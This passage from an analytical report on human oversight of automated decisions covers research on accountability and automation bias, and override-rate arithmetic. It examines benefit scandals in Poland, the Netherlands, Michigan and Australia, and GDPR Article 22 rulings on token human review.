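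Psychologists have other reasons to prefer process accountability. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to justify oneself improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must know that they will have to justify it, and they must not know what answer their audience wants. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about the process than about a particular outcome. If officers know that their manager wants fraud flags upheld, they will mostly get better at writing reasons for upholding them.

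*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment in which Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau compared the two kinds of accountability. Participants made simulated investments on behalf of someone else. Those who expected to explain the outcome took more risks that were likely to profit themselves at the other person's expense than those who expected to explain their decision process. The experiment concerned selfishness rather than inattention, so it supports process accountability for overseers only indirectly.

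In the classic experiment on automation, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid, and varied what they were accountable for. Automation bias fell when people were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both are closer to outcomes than to process, so the result points in a somewhat different direction from Lerner and Tetlock, but it need not contradict them. Participants in a simulation meet the aid's failures within a single session, so carelessness soon affects their results. In an office with one false flag in 1,000, the effect might not show up for months.

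A newer experiment with AI advice, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), was less encouraging. It asked people to select job applicants using a dashboard with recommendations from an imperfect system. Some received only general information, some also learned that the system could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

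A possible explanation is that being told you are responsible is different from expecting someone to question you. If so, stating the responsibility in the officer's job description will do very little, and the agency needs a supervisor who asks questions. The supervisor should ask about upheld flags as often as cleared ones, since officers who must justify only their overrides have a reason to stop overriding. Even then, an officer can open a record without reading it or paste the same sentence into every file, so process accountability depends on how well the supervisor can tell whether officers have read the records.

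### Making the job worth doing

All of these methods give overseers a reason to check even if they find it unpleasant. An agency can also try to make checking less unpleasant. In the model this lowers c(e), so the same bonus or concern for applicants produces more effort.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. Some felt useless or bored. One participant, who set out to stop students from failing because of an AI mistake, had a better experience than the others.

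Faas and colleagues drew on these workshops and on research on job satisfaction to derive 12 considerations for designing oversight. These include using a variety of skills, contributing something meaningful, understanding the AI and one's own role, and getting feedback on the effects of one's interventions. Participants wanted to begin with the AI's least certain answers because their help was most needed there.

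*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. Their doubt was largely justified, because the lecturer was still assessing the quality of the comments and did not feed them continuously into the system.

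In week nine the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other and send messages to students. They also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments. All but one of the tutors then reported a greater sense of mastery, and most liked being able to choose what to review. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, and all but one rated it as no more social than before. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't give overseers a sense of impact if the organisation does nothing visible with what they find.

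The benefits agency could easily tell officers what happened after they cleared a flag, for example that the applicant was paid on time or that the software company fixed the address matching. It could also rotate officers between tasks, as airports do. The security officers in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed position about every 20 minutes. The agency could also stop judging the people who check fraud flags by how much fraud they stop, which would remove their conflict of interest.

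Neither study by Faas and colleagues measured whether happier overseers catch more errors, and they may not. Some workshop participants considered checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to grade. An officer free to choose files might likewise read the strange ones and skip the dull ones, although a wrong address in a dull file can harm someone just as much. The agency could let officers choose the order of their work but still select some files at random.

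### Override rates

Managers often want a single number, and the easiest one to collect is how often officers override the system. If a share p of flags is false, an officer who catches a share q of those and wrongly clears a share f of the correct ones has an override rate of

pq + (1 − p)f

The same rate can therefore result from very different work. The table shows the expected results for five officers who each receive 1,000 flags, 10 of them false.

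| What the officer does | Overrides | False flags caught | Correct flags wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads carefully and makes no mistakes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Clears 10 flags at random | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Reads carefully, then clears more to reach a 5% target | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Clears 50 flags at random to reach a 5% target | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

To meet a target of 5%, even a perfect officer has to clear 40 correctly flagged files. A lazy officer can meet it by clearing files at random without reading them. This fits Almog's finding that workers deferred to an AI less often, and became less accurate, when their evaluator could see how often they deferred.

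A low rate alone proves nothing either. A perfect officer would have a rate of 1% in this example, but 0.1% if the AI made only one error in 1,000 files. To interpret the rate, a manager has to know roughly how many flags are false, which requires someone to examine a random sample properly. In their seminar report, Langer and colleagues suggest measuring whether overseers detect and override erroneous outputs, which is the q in the formula. Planting known errors measures q directly, and planting flags known to be correct measures f.

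Override rates are still a good reason to look closer. If one officer clears 4% of flags and a colleague with similar files clears none, at least one of them is probably doing something wrong, though the rates don't show which.

### Reviewing the reviewers

Someone has to plant the test cases, question the officers and examine the random samples. Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the law should expect overseers to fail and plan for it. He borrows safeguards from democracies, where officeholders must give reasons, serve limited terms, share decisions with others and answer to outsiders. Because these safeguards apply to everyone, they don't imply that any particular official is dishonest, and they may be less insulting than a manager's suspicion of one employee.

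Gaube and colleagues describe what such layers might look like. One person corrects individual outputs, another looks for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained, and a compliance officer enforces the legal requirements. In the benefits office, a senior officer might notice that a tenth of flagged applicants had recently moved house, a pattern no one would see by reading files one at a time.

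Reviewers also need a reason to check, and on simple assumptions they have less of one than the officer does. If one flag in 100 is false and the officer catches half of those, the reviewer faces only one wrong decision in 200. Under accuracy pay, the agency would have to double the reward to get the same effort from the reviewer as from the officer, and raise it further if the officer caught more of the false flags. The officer may also relax, knowing that someone else will look. A flight-simulation experiment that Kupfer and colleagues cite found crews just as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so adding a second person may not help.

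Seeding also works for reviewers. The agency can give them files that it knows the officer decided wrongly, and the bonuses cost less in total because reviewers see only a sample. But whoever runs the seeding could neglect it too, and adding more layers of checking only moves that problem to whoever is at the top.

The chain of checking ends with someone who has a personal stake in the decision. An applicant who wrongly loses sickness benefit has a strong reason to find the mistake, and that reason does not weaken as the AI improves, because the applicant has only one case. Appeals are therefore an important check on both overseers and reviewers, provided that the agency explains its decisions well enough for applicants to contest them. But appeals miss some errors, since some people are too ill to appeal and nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received.

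## Caseload pressure and rubber-stamping in public decisions

An appeal can correct a wrong decision, but often only after the applicant has gone months without income, so it is better if the officer catches the false flag first. Yet an agency can easily organise the work so that even an officer who cares about applicants starts rubber-stamping, or approving the system's outputs without properly reading the files.

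Public bodies in Poland, the Netherlands, Michigan and Australia used software to sort or accuse people who claimed benefits, and all four systems were examined by courts or public inquiries. Only the Dutch software learned from data. The others applied fixed rules or compared databases, so they should not be called AI. They are still relevant to AI oversight, because an officer with too little time to check a flag has the same problem whatever kind of software raised it.

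### How an office discourages checking

The most obvious way is a volume target. As an illustration, suppose an officer has six hours a day for files, after meetings and phone calls. Approving a flag unread takes 2 minutes and checking one properly takes 20. If the target is n files a day, the most the officer can check properly is

(360 − 2n) / 18

because each proper check takes 18 minutes longer than an approval.

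| Files per day | Average minutes per file | Files the officer can check properly | Share of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20 | 18 | 100% |
| 30 | 12 | 16.7 | 56% |
| 60 | 6 | 13.3 | 22% |
| 120 | 3 | 6.7 | 6% |
| 180 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

An officer who meets a target of six minutes per file has to approve more than three-quarters of the files unread, even though the target may look tolerable to a manager. A proper check takes as long as approving ten files unread, so even a conscientious officer can check more files only by missing the target or working unpaid overtime.

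Many systems also make acceptance the default. If a flag takes effect unless someone clears it by a deadline, an officer who falls behind approves the remaining flags without reviewing them.

Requiring written reasons only for an override also makes it slower to disagree with the system than to agree. If the explanation takes 10 minutes, finding and clearing a false flag takes 28 minutes longer than upholding it unread. The British Home Office's IPIC tool recommends next steps in immigration enforcement cases. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and publicised in 2024. The Home Office describes IPIC as rules-based and says a person reviews every recommendation.

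Savings targets do the most damage when meeting them depends on officers upholding the system's flags. Suppose the benefits agency expects 10,000 flags, each worth €1,000, and budgets for €10 million in savings. If a third of the flags are false, officers who check carefully will save only €6.7 million. On paper they will have cost the agency €3.3 million, although they did nothing wrong, and their managers will have to explain the shortfall.

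### Poland: a clerk who could change the profile

Polish job centres began profiling unemployed people in 2014. A clerk asked each person a set of questions and entered the answers, and a computer scored them and assigned the person one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system treated as furthest from employment, could get very little.

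Formally, clerks made the final decision and could change the profile the computer assigned to an unemployed person. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, about one in 170. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, later attributed the low rate to clerks' lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and belief that the computer was objective.

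Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded in 2018 that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, which suggests that the low override rate left wrong profiles in place. The rate may also understate how often staff intervened, since some reportedly learned to adjust the answers until the computer produced the profile they wanted. These adjustments were a form of oversight, but they left no record that anyone could use to correct the scoring.

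Unemployed people had no proper way to appeal against a profile. In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the data job centres could collect should have been set out in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, and a new employment services act replaced the underlying law in June 2025. People who had gone without help were not offered compensation through a scheme like the Dutch or Australian ones. The reform was institutional and did not single out individual clerks or managers for punishment.

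### The Netherlands: a risk score without reasons

The Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefit. As Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains, the score was meant to measure the risk that an application was inaccurate. The self-learning model adjusted itself from experience without anyone reprogramming it, and it flagged people without Dutch nationality more often.

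When the model flagged someone, a civil servant had to review the file by hand. But the reviewer received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). A reviewer in that position must either investigate everything in the file or assume the score is high for a good reason. More time would make a full investigation easier, but an explanation of the score would help much more. There is little public information about how many high scores the reviewers rejected, so this case is weaker evidence about caseload than the Polish one.

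The scores also explain only part of the harm. Officials treated small mistakes as fraud and reclaimed whole years of benefit, often tens of thousands of euros from a single family. An innocent administrative error could set off a fraud investigation, AP reported from the first parliamentary inquiry in 2020. Someone had made each of these decisions deliberately. *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (NL Times, 2023) quotes testimony from a later inquiry: "They were not automated decisions."

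Dutch authorities labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, and some lost their jobs, marriages, health or homes, according to DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). The whole government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but prosecutors decided that month not to bring criminal charges against the tax authority or its officials. The Dutch data protection regulator later fined the authority.

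The government's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) put the number of recognised victims at 43,753 by the end of 2025 and the total cost of the compensation operation at about €6.9 billion. Victims had received an average of about €40,400 after their full assessment. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with the government in their parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The government has not yet carried out a promised review of the cases in which authorities took children into care, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

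The redress operation has also struggled with large caseloads. Staff first gave each parent a quick test and later a full assessment, which recognised 14,805 victims the quick test had missed. Seven sources told the newspaper *NRC* that at least 20,000 parents wrongly received compensation (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). The finance ministry did not expressly deny this, but said nobody could give a sound figure without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, the official count of victims is far too high.

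### Michigan: accusation by questionnaire

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that compared workers' benefit claims with employers' records. When the two differed, MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer used. If the worker did not answer within about ten days, or gave an answer that matched one of the system's rules, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud. Michigan then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

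The agency had removed human review from the decision in these cases. It had also cut about 400 staff, roughly a third of its workforce, around the time it introduced MiDAS. Workers could appeal, but many first learned of the accusation when the state began to collect, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

The agency stopped the automatic fraud findings in 2015 and reviewed the old ones. It found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 others in which an employee had been involved to some degree (Robert Charette, *IEEE Spectrum*, 2018). The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what the employees contributed. But even with employees involved, the rate of wrongful fraud findings was disastrous by any ordinary standard.

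Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 its Supreme Court allowed the victims to sue the state for damages under the state constitution, and that autumn the state agreed to pay a further $20 million in a settlement. A separate federal suit against individual officials and contractors failed on appeal in 2023. The state tightened its rules on fraud findings and chose a contractor to replace MiDAS. The main consequences were therefore the cost to public funds and the decision to replace the software.

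### Australia: a savings plan with no room for staff

Robodebt, a data-matching scheme to recover supposed overpayments of social security, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reproduces long passages from the Royal Commission's report on the scheme. For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records and picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

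Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 of these "interventions" for three past financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. It therefore required recipients to explain the discrepancy themselves, online. If they did not, the software spread their yearly income evenly over the fortnights in question and calculated a debt from those averages.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and rightly claimed benefit for the other half. Averaging their income over the year makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 in each fortnight without work, so they appear to owe money. Australian law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight. A careful officer who applied averaging would have calculated the same false debt.

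Failing to reply thus had the same effect as accepting, even though pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of recipients made contact. The full online system started in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online scheme. The Royal Commission found that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in that phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

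In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. In early 2017, when newspapers were reporting many false debts, the government defended the scheme instead of stopping it. Karen Harfield, then a general manager at the Department of Human Services, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions, according to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022).

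The scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. Some went hungry, and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, on top of an earlier A$112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government has since announced a law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests.

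Individual accountability went further than in the other three cases, but not very far. A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of the other department preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison. It referred no one to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence for a criminal case, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

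### Language models and the asylum backlog

The Home Office has trialled a language model for summarising asylum interviews that is closer to the AI public bodies are buying now than any of these systems. About 90,000 cases were waiting for a first decision during the trial. The department's 2025 evaluation found that the summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. About 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed them from the trial. Fewer than half of the users who tested the tool thought it gave them the correct information.

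The caseworker still makes the decision and can still read the transcript, but the 23 minutes saved come largely from reading less of it. A caseworker who checked every summary against the full interview would lose much of that saving. If managers raise the daily target to match the saving, caseworkers will not be able to both meet it and check every summary. The evaluation describes a public body under heavy pressure using AI that makes mistakes often enough for checking to matter. It does not show that managers raised the target or that anyone wrongly lost an asylum claim.

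### Was caseload the cause?

Poland fits the caseload explanation best. Clerks were formally allowed to change the profile but hardly ever did, and they had too little time. Even there, fear of supervisors and trust in the computer could also explain why clerks made so few changes, and nobody tested whether clerks with fewer clients would have changed more profiles.

In the Netherlands, harsh policy explains more than caseload pressure does. An officer with a whole day for each file could have noticed that a parent had only forgotten a signature, but would still have had to reclaim everything under the tax authority's reading of the law. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. The second parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of government, as NL Times reported in *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), and found that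 the courts had offered citizens no protection. The National Ombudsman had been publishing warnings since 2010. The design of the benefit made things worse. The authority pays childcare benefit as an advance and settles the amount later, as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) explains for Dutch benefits in general, so a family may have spent the money long before learning that it must pay it back.

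Michigan's errors came partly from bad data and partly from a bad definition of fraud. Two records can differ because of an employer's typing error or a worker's honest mistake, and neither is fraud. Staff who follow a rule that treats a missing reply as evidence of dishonesty will repeat the rule's errors. This may be why the cases with some human involvement still went wrong so often.

Australia came close to testing whether having employees handle the cases would prevent unlawful debts. In 2015, before the online system started, the department ran a manual version in which employees followed the same unlawful rule of relying on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. More staff or more time per case would not have made those debts lawful unless officers had also gone back to asking employers what the person earned in each fortnight.

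Caseload was nevertheless a root cause of Robodebt, but its effect came when the policy was designed, before it could exhaust the clerks. Political pressure led the government to set a savings target that required more cases than its officers could investigate, and averaging let it pursue those cases without investigating them. The unlawful policy was therefore partly a way of coping with the caseload, so the two are not rival explanations.

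There is also reason to be suspicious when managers blame workload. It is a good excuse for a clerk who cannot control the number of files, but not for the person who assigned them. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants 'lost their way' and broke rules* (2024) reports that the public service taskforce found that some senior officials had delegated unsustainable amounts of work to junior staff, and that this later served as a justification for neglecting legal and ethical risks.

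### What minimum times and caseload caps would fix

A minimum review time sets the least time an officer must spend on each file. A caseload cap limits how many files an agency may assign to one person. Both would have helped the Polish clerks if the job centres had also hired more clerks. They would also stop managers from quietly raising targets when an AI saves time.

Their effect on Robodebt is harder to judge. Suppose the law had required an officer to spend five hours on each of the 866,857 cases, and that each officer worked 1,500 hours a year at a cost of A$120,000. The reviews would have cost about A$350 million, less than a third of the A$1.1 billion in savings promised in the Cabinet proposal. Wages alone might not have stopped the scheme. But if officers had used those hours to find out what people had really earned, they would have discovered that many of the debts did not exist,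 and the promised savings would have disappeared.

A minimum time would have achieved nothing if the officers had spent the five hours applying the averaging rule. It also would not have given Dutch reviewers the reasons behind a risk score, or ensured that a Michigan worker received a notice. A minimum time is also easy to fake, because an officer can leave a file open and do something else. The legal test for real human involvement depends on more than the time spent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended neither a cap nor a minimum time. Among other things, it recommended disclosing legal advice to Cabinet, listening to frontline staff and giving people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, which fits the causes it found.

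A cap without extra staff produces a queue, and the Dutch redress operation shows how bad a queue can get. By the end of 2025, courts, which couldn't supply more staff, had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times. One route for extra compensation was handling about 300 applications a month in September 2026 and needed to reach at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

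Who suffers from the queue depends on whether the sickness benefit is paid while a flagged file waits for review. If a flag stops payment until an officer has read the file, a cap of 18 files a day protects the quality of the decision but leaves the applicant without money for longer. If payment continues until then, the agency bears the cost of the delay and has a reason to hire more officers, but it will also keep paying some fraudsters and may never recover that money.

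## When the law treats human review as a token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has restricted decisions made without human involvement since May 2018, well before the EU passed the AI Act. An organisation can avoid the restriction by putting a person into the process, so courts and regulators have had to decide when that person's involvement is real.

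### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a social benefit is a legal effect, according to the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party, an advisory body made up of the EU's data protection authorities, read Article 22 as a general ban that protects people even if they never complain.

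The ban has three exceptions. The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must still be able to give their own view, contest the outcome and have a human look at the decision. For sensitive data such as health records, the controller also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

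The benefits agency is a controller and its files contain a lot of health data, so in practice it could let the system stop payments on its own only if a law with proper safeguards allowed this. Such a law is possible, since the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which lawmakers may authorise automated decisions. The Working Party also accepts that a company may need full automation when there are too many cases for human involvement to be practical, for instance to shortlist candidates from tens of thousands of job applications. Organisations with too many files to review can therefore sometimes lawfully automate decisions instead of relying on token human review.

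### Why a nominal reviewer is tempting

If a person is really involved in a decision, the decision is not based "solely" on automated processing, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The controller then needs no exception and does not have to offer human intervention afterwards. The rest of the GDPR still applies, but adding one person to the process can remove most of the duties specific to automated decisions.

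One of these is the duty to explain. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises the Amsterdam Court of Appeal for limiting this right to solely automated decisions, arguing that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person formally makes the decision. The Austrian data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020. The final AI Act partly fills the gap with a right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems, even if a person made the decision.

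Proper review also costs much more than nominal review. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 flags a year and, as before, an officer needs 20 minutes to check a flag properly and 2 minutes to approve it unread. Proper checks take about 3,000 more hours a year, which costs €120,000 at €40 an hour. If the chance of anyone proving that the review was a sham is 1%, the penalty would have to exceed €12 million for proper review to be cheaper. This leaves out the value of catching errors, but most of that value goes to applicants.

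### The Working Party's test

The Working Party foresaw the problem and warned that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the system's profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count, human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller's impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, should also record how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

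The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in May 2018, endorsed these guidelines. Courts use them, although they are not binding.

The benefits officer would lack the authority the test requires if only a senior manager could release a payment. An officer whose screen showed only the word "flagged" would lack the required data, as would the Dutch civil servants who received risk scores without reasons.

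"Actual influence" is harder to apply. It makes more sense to test whether an officer would have cleared a flag if it had been false than to require, as a literal reading might, that the officer change some outcomes. An officer who carefully checks 50 correct flags will rightly change none of them. But an ordinary case file can't show what the officer would have done with a false flag.

### SCHUFA: a score that decides

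SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to pay their debts and sends the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

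In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, considered whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. It set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

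The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the bank would not have the information to explain it. They also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban that applies even if no one invokes it. They left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

The CJEU looked at how lenders used the score in practice, so it did not need to examine what a bank employee did, even if an employee had signed every refusal. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU took its description of lenders' practice from the referring court, so the result could be different if there is evidence that lenders often depart from the score.

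How far the ruling applies to a benefits office depends on who calculates the flags. If an outside company calculates them and sends them to the agency, and officers nearly always uphold them, the company is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If the agency runs the software itself, the flag and the decision come from the same organisation, so a court would more naturally ask whether the officer's review was a token gesture.

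A reviewer's high rate of agreement with the system is weak evidence that the review is a token gesture, because even a careful officer upholds nearly every flag when few are false. If a court relied on agreement alone, controllers would have a reason to demand more overrides, including wrong ones.

### Dun & Bradstreet: an explanation someone can use

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its assessment, and the dispute led to the CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

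According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it applied, but it does not have to hand over its algorithm. If it claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

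The case matters for human review, although it was not about a human reviewer. An applicant who learns that a flag was caused by two different addresses can send proof of the move, which gives the officer something to examine. And a controller that can explain a flag to the applicant has little excuse for not explaining it to the officer before the decision.

### Uber and Ola: a review team without evidence

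London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), took the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to court in Amsterdam. Four of the drivers had lost access to their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond those the software provided.

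In 2021 the district court accepted this account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court found "meaningful human intervention" because specialised staff investigated each signal and two of them had to agree.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. It found that the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court, 2023). BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and that there was no sign anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary adds that the court saw no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team, based in Kraków, had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before making a final decision.

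The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before the deactivation, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. An interview is fairly good evidence of real review, since the driver can give the reviewer information that is not in the software's data. But it does not prove that the reviewer was willing to change their mind.

The two courts heard much the same description of the review team but disagreed about whether a description was enough. The appeal court's approach fits the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires the controller to be able to show that it complies. It is also the only practical approach, because a driver in London cannot find out what two employees in Kraków did with a file.

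In the linked rulings, drivers had asked how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares, and how Ola used a fraud probability score. The Ola request also covered an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. Metikoš reports that the court largely granted the requests and required an explanation of the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight. It rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Uber did not fully comply, and the district court later ordered it to pay penalties, the drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584 000 in penalties*.

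### Rulings and guidance since 2025

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and for not telling drivers enough about automated decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems blocked drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently over low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

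The fine is enormous, but we can learn little from it about token review. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case, attributes the breach to the "complete absence of human intervention". Other companies might conclude that they need to appoint reviewers, and the cheapest reviewer is one who approves everything. The fine discourages sham review only if regulators are prepared to investigate what reviewers do.

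In draft guidance put out for consultation in March 2025, the Dutch authority argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). An officer who could clear a false flag but never does would not meet the second requirement. In April 2026 the authority consulted on a further draft about explanations. It had just published a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention, which is of little use to them because people have to invoke it themselves.

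PPC Land also lists rulings on credit checks. In September 2025 the Austrian authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. In November a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. These cases show regulators and courts applying the rules on automated decisions to more businesses, but they concern scoring rather than the quality of human review. The 2023 Uber ruling is still the most useful precedent on human review that is mainly a formality.

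A new Dutch class action may test the law on decisions made without any human review. Stichting WIE International, a foundation acting for drivers in seven countries, alleges in its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that Uber sets pay and allocates rides without human intervention. It cites a provisional estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data earned less per hour as a result, losing €7,508 a year on average. These are one party's claims. If the court accepts that Article 22 covers such decisions, Uber could hardly solve the problem by having someone approve the price of every ride, so it would need to rely on one of the exceptions or change the system.

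### Changing the rule

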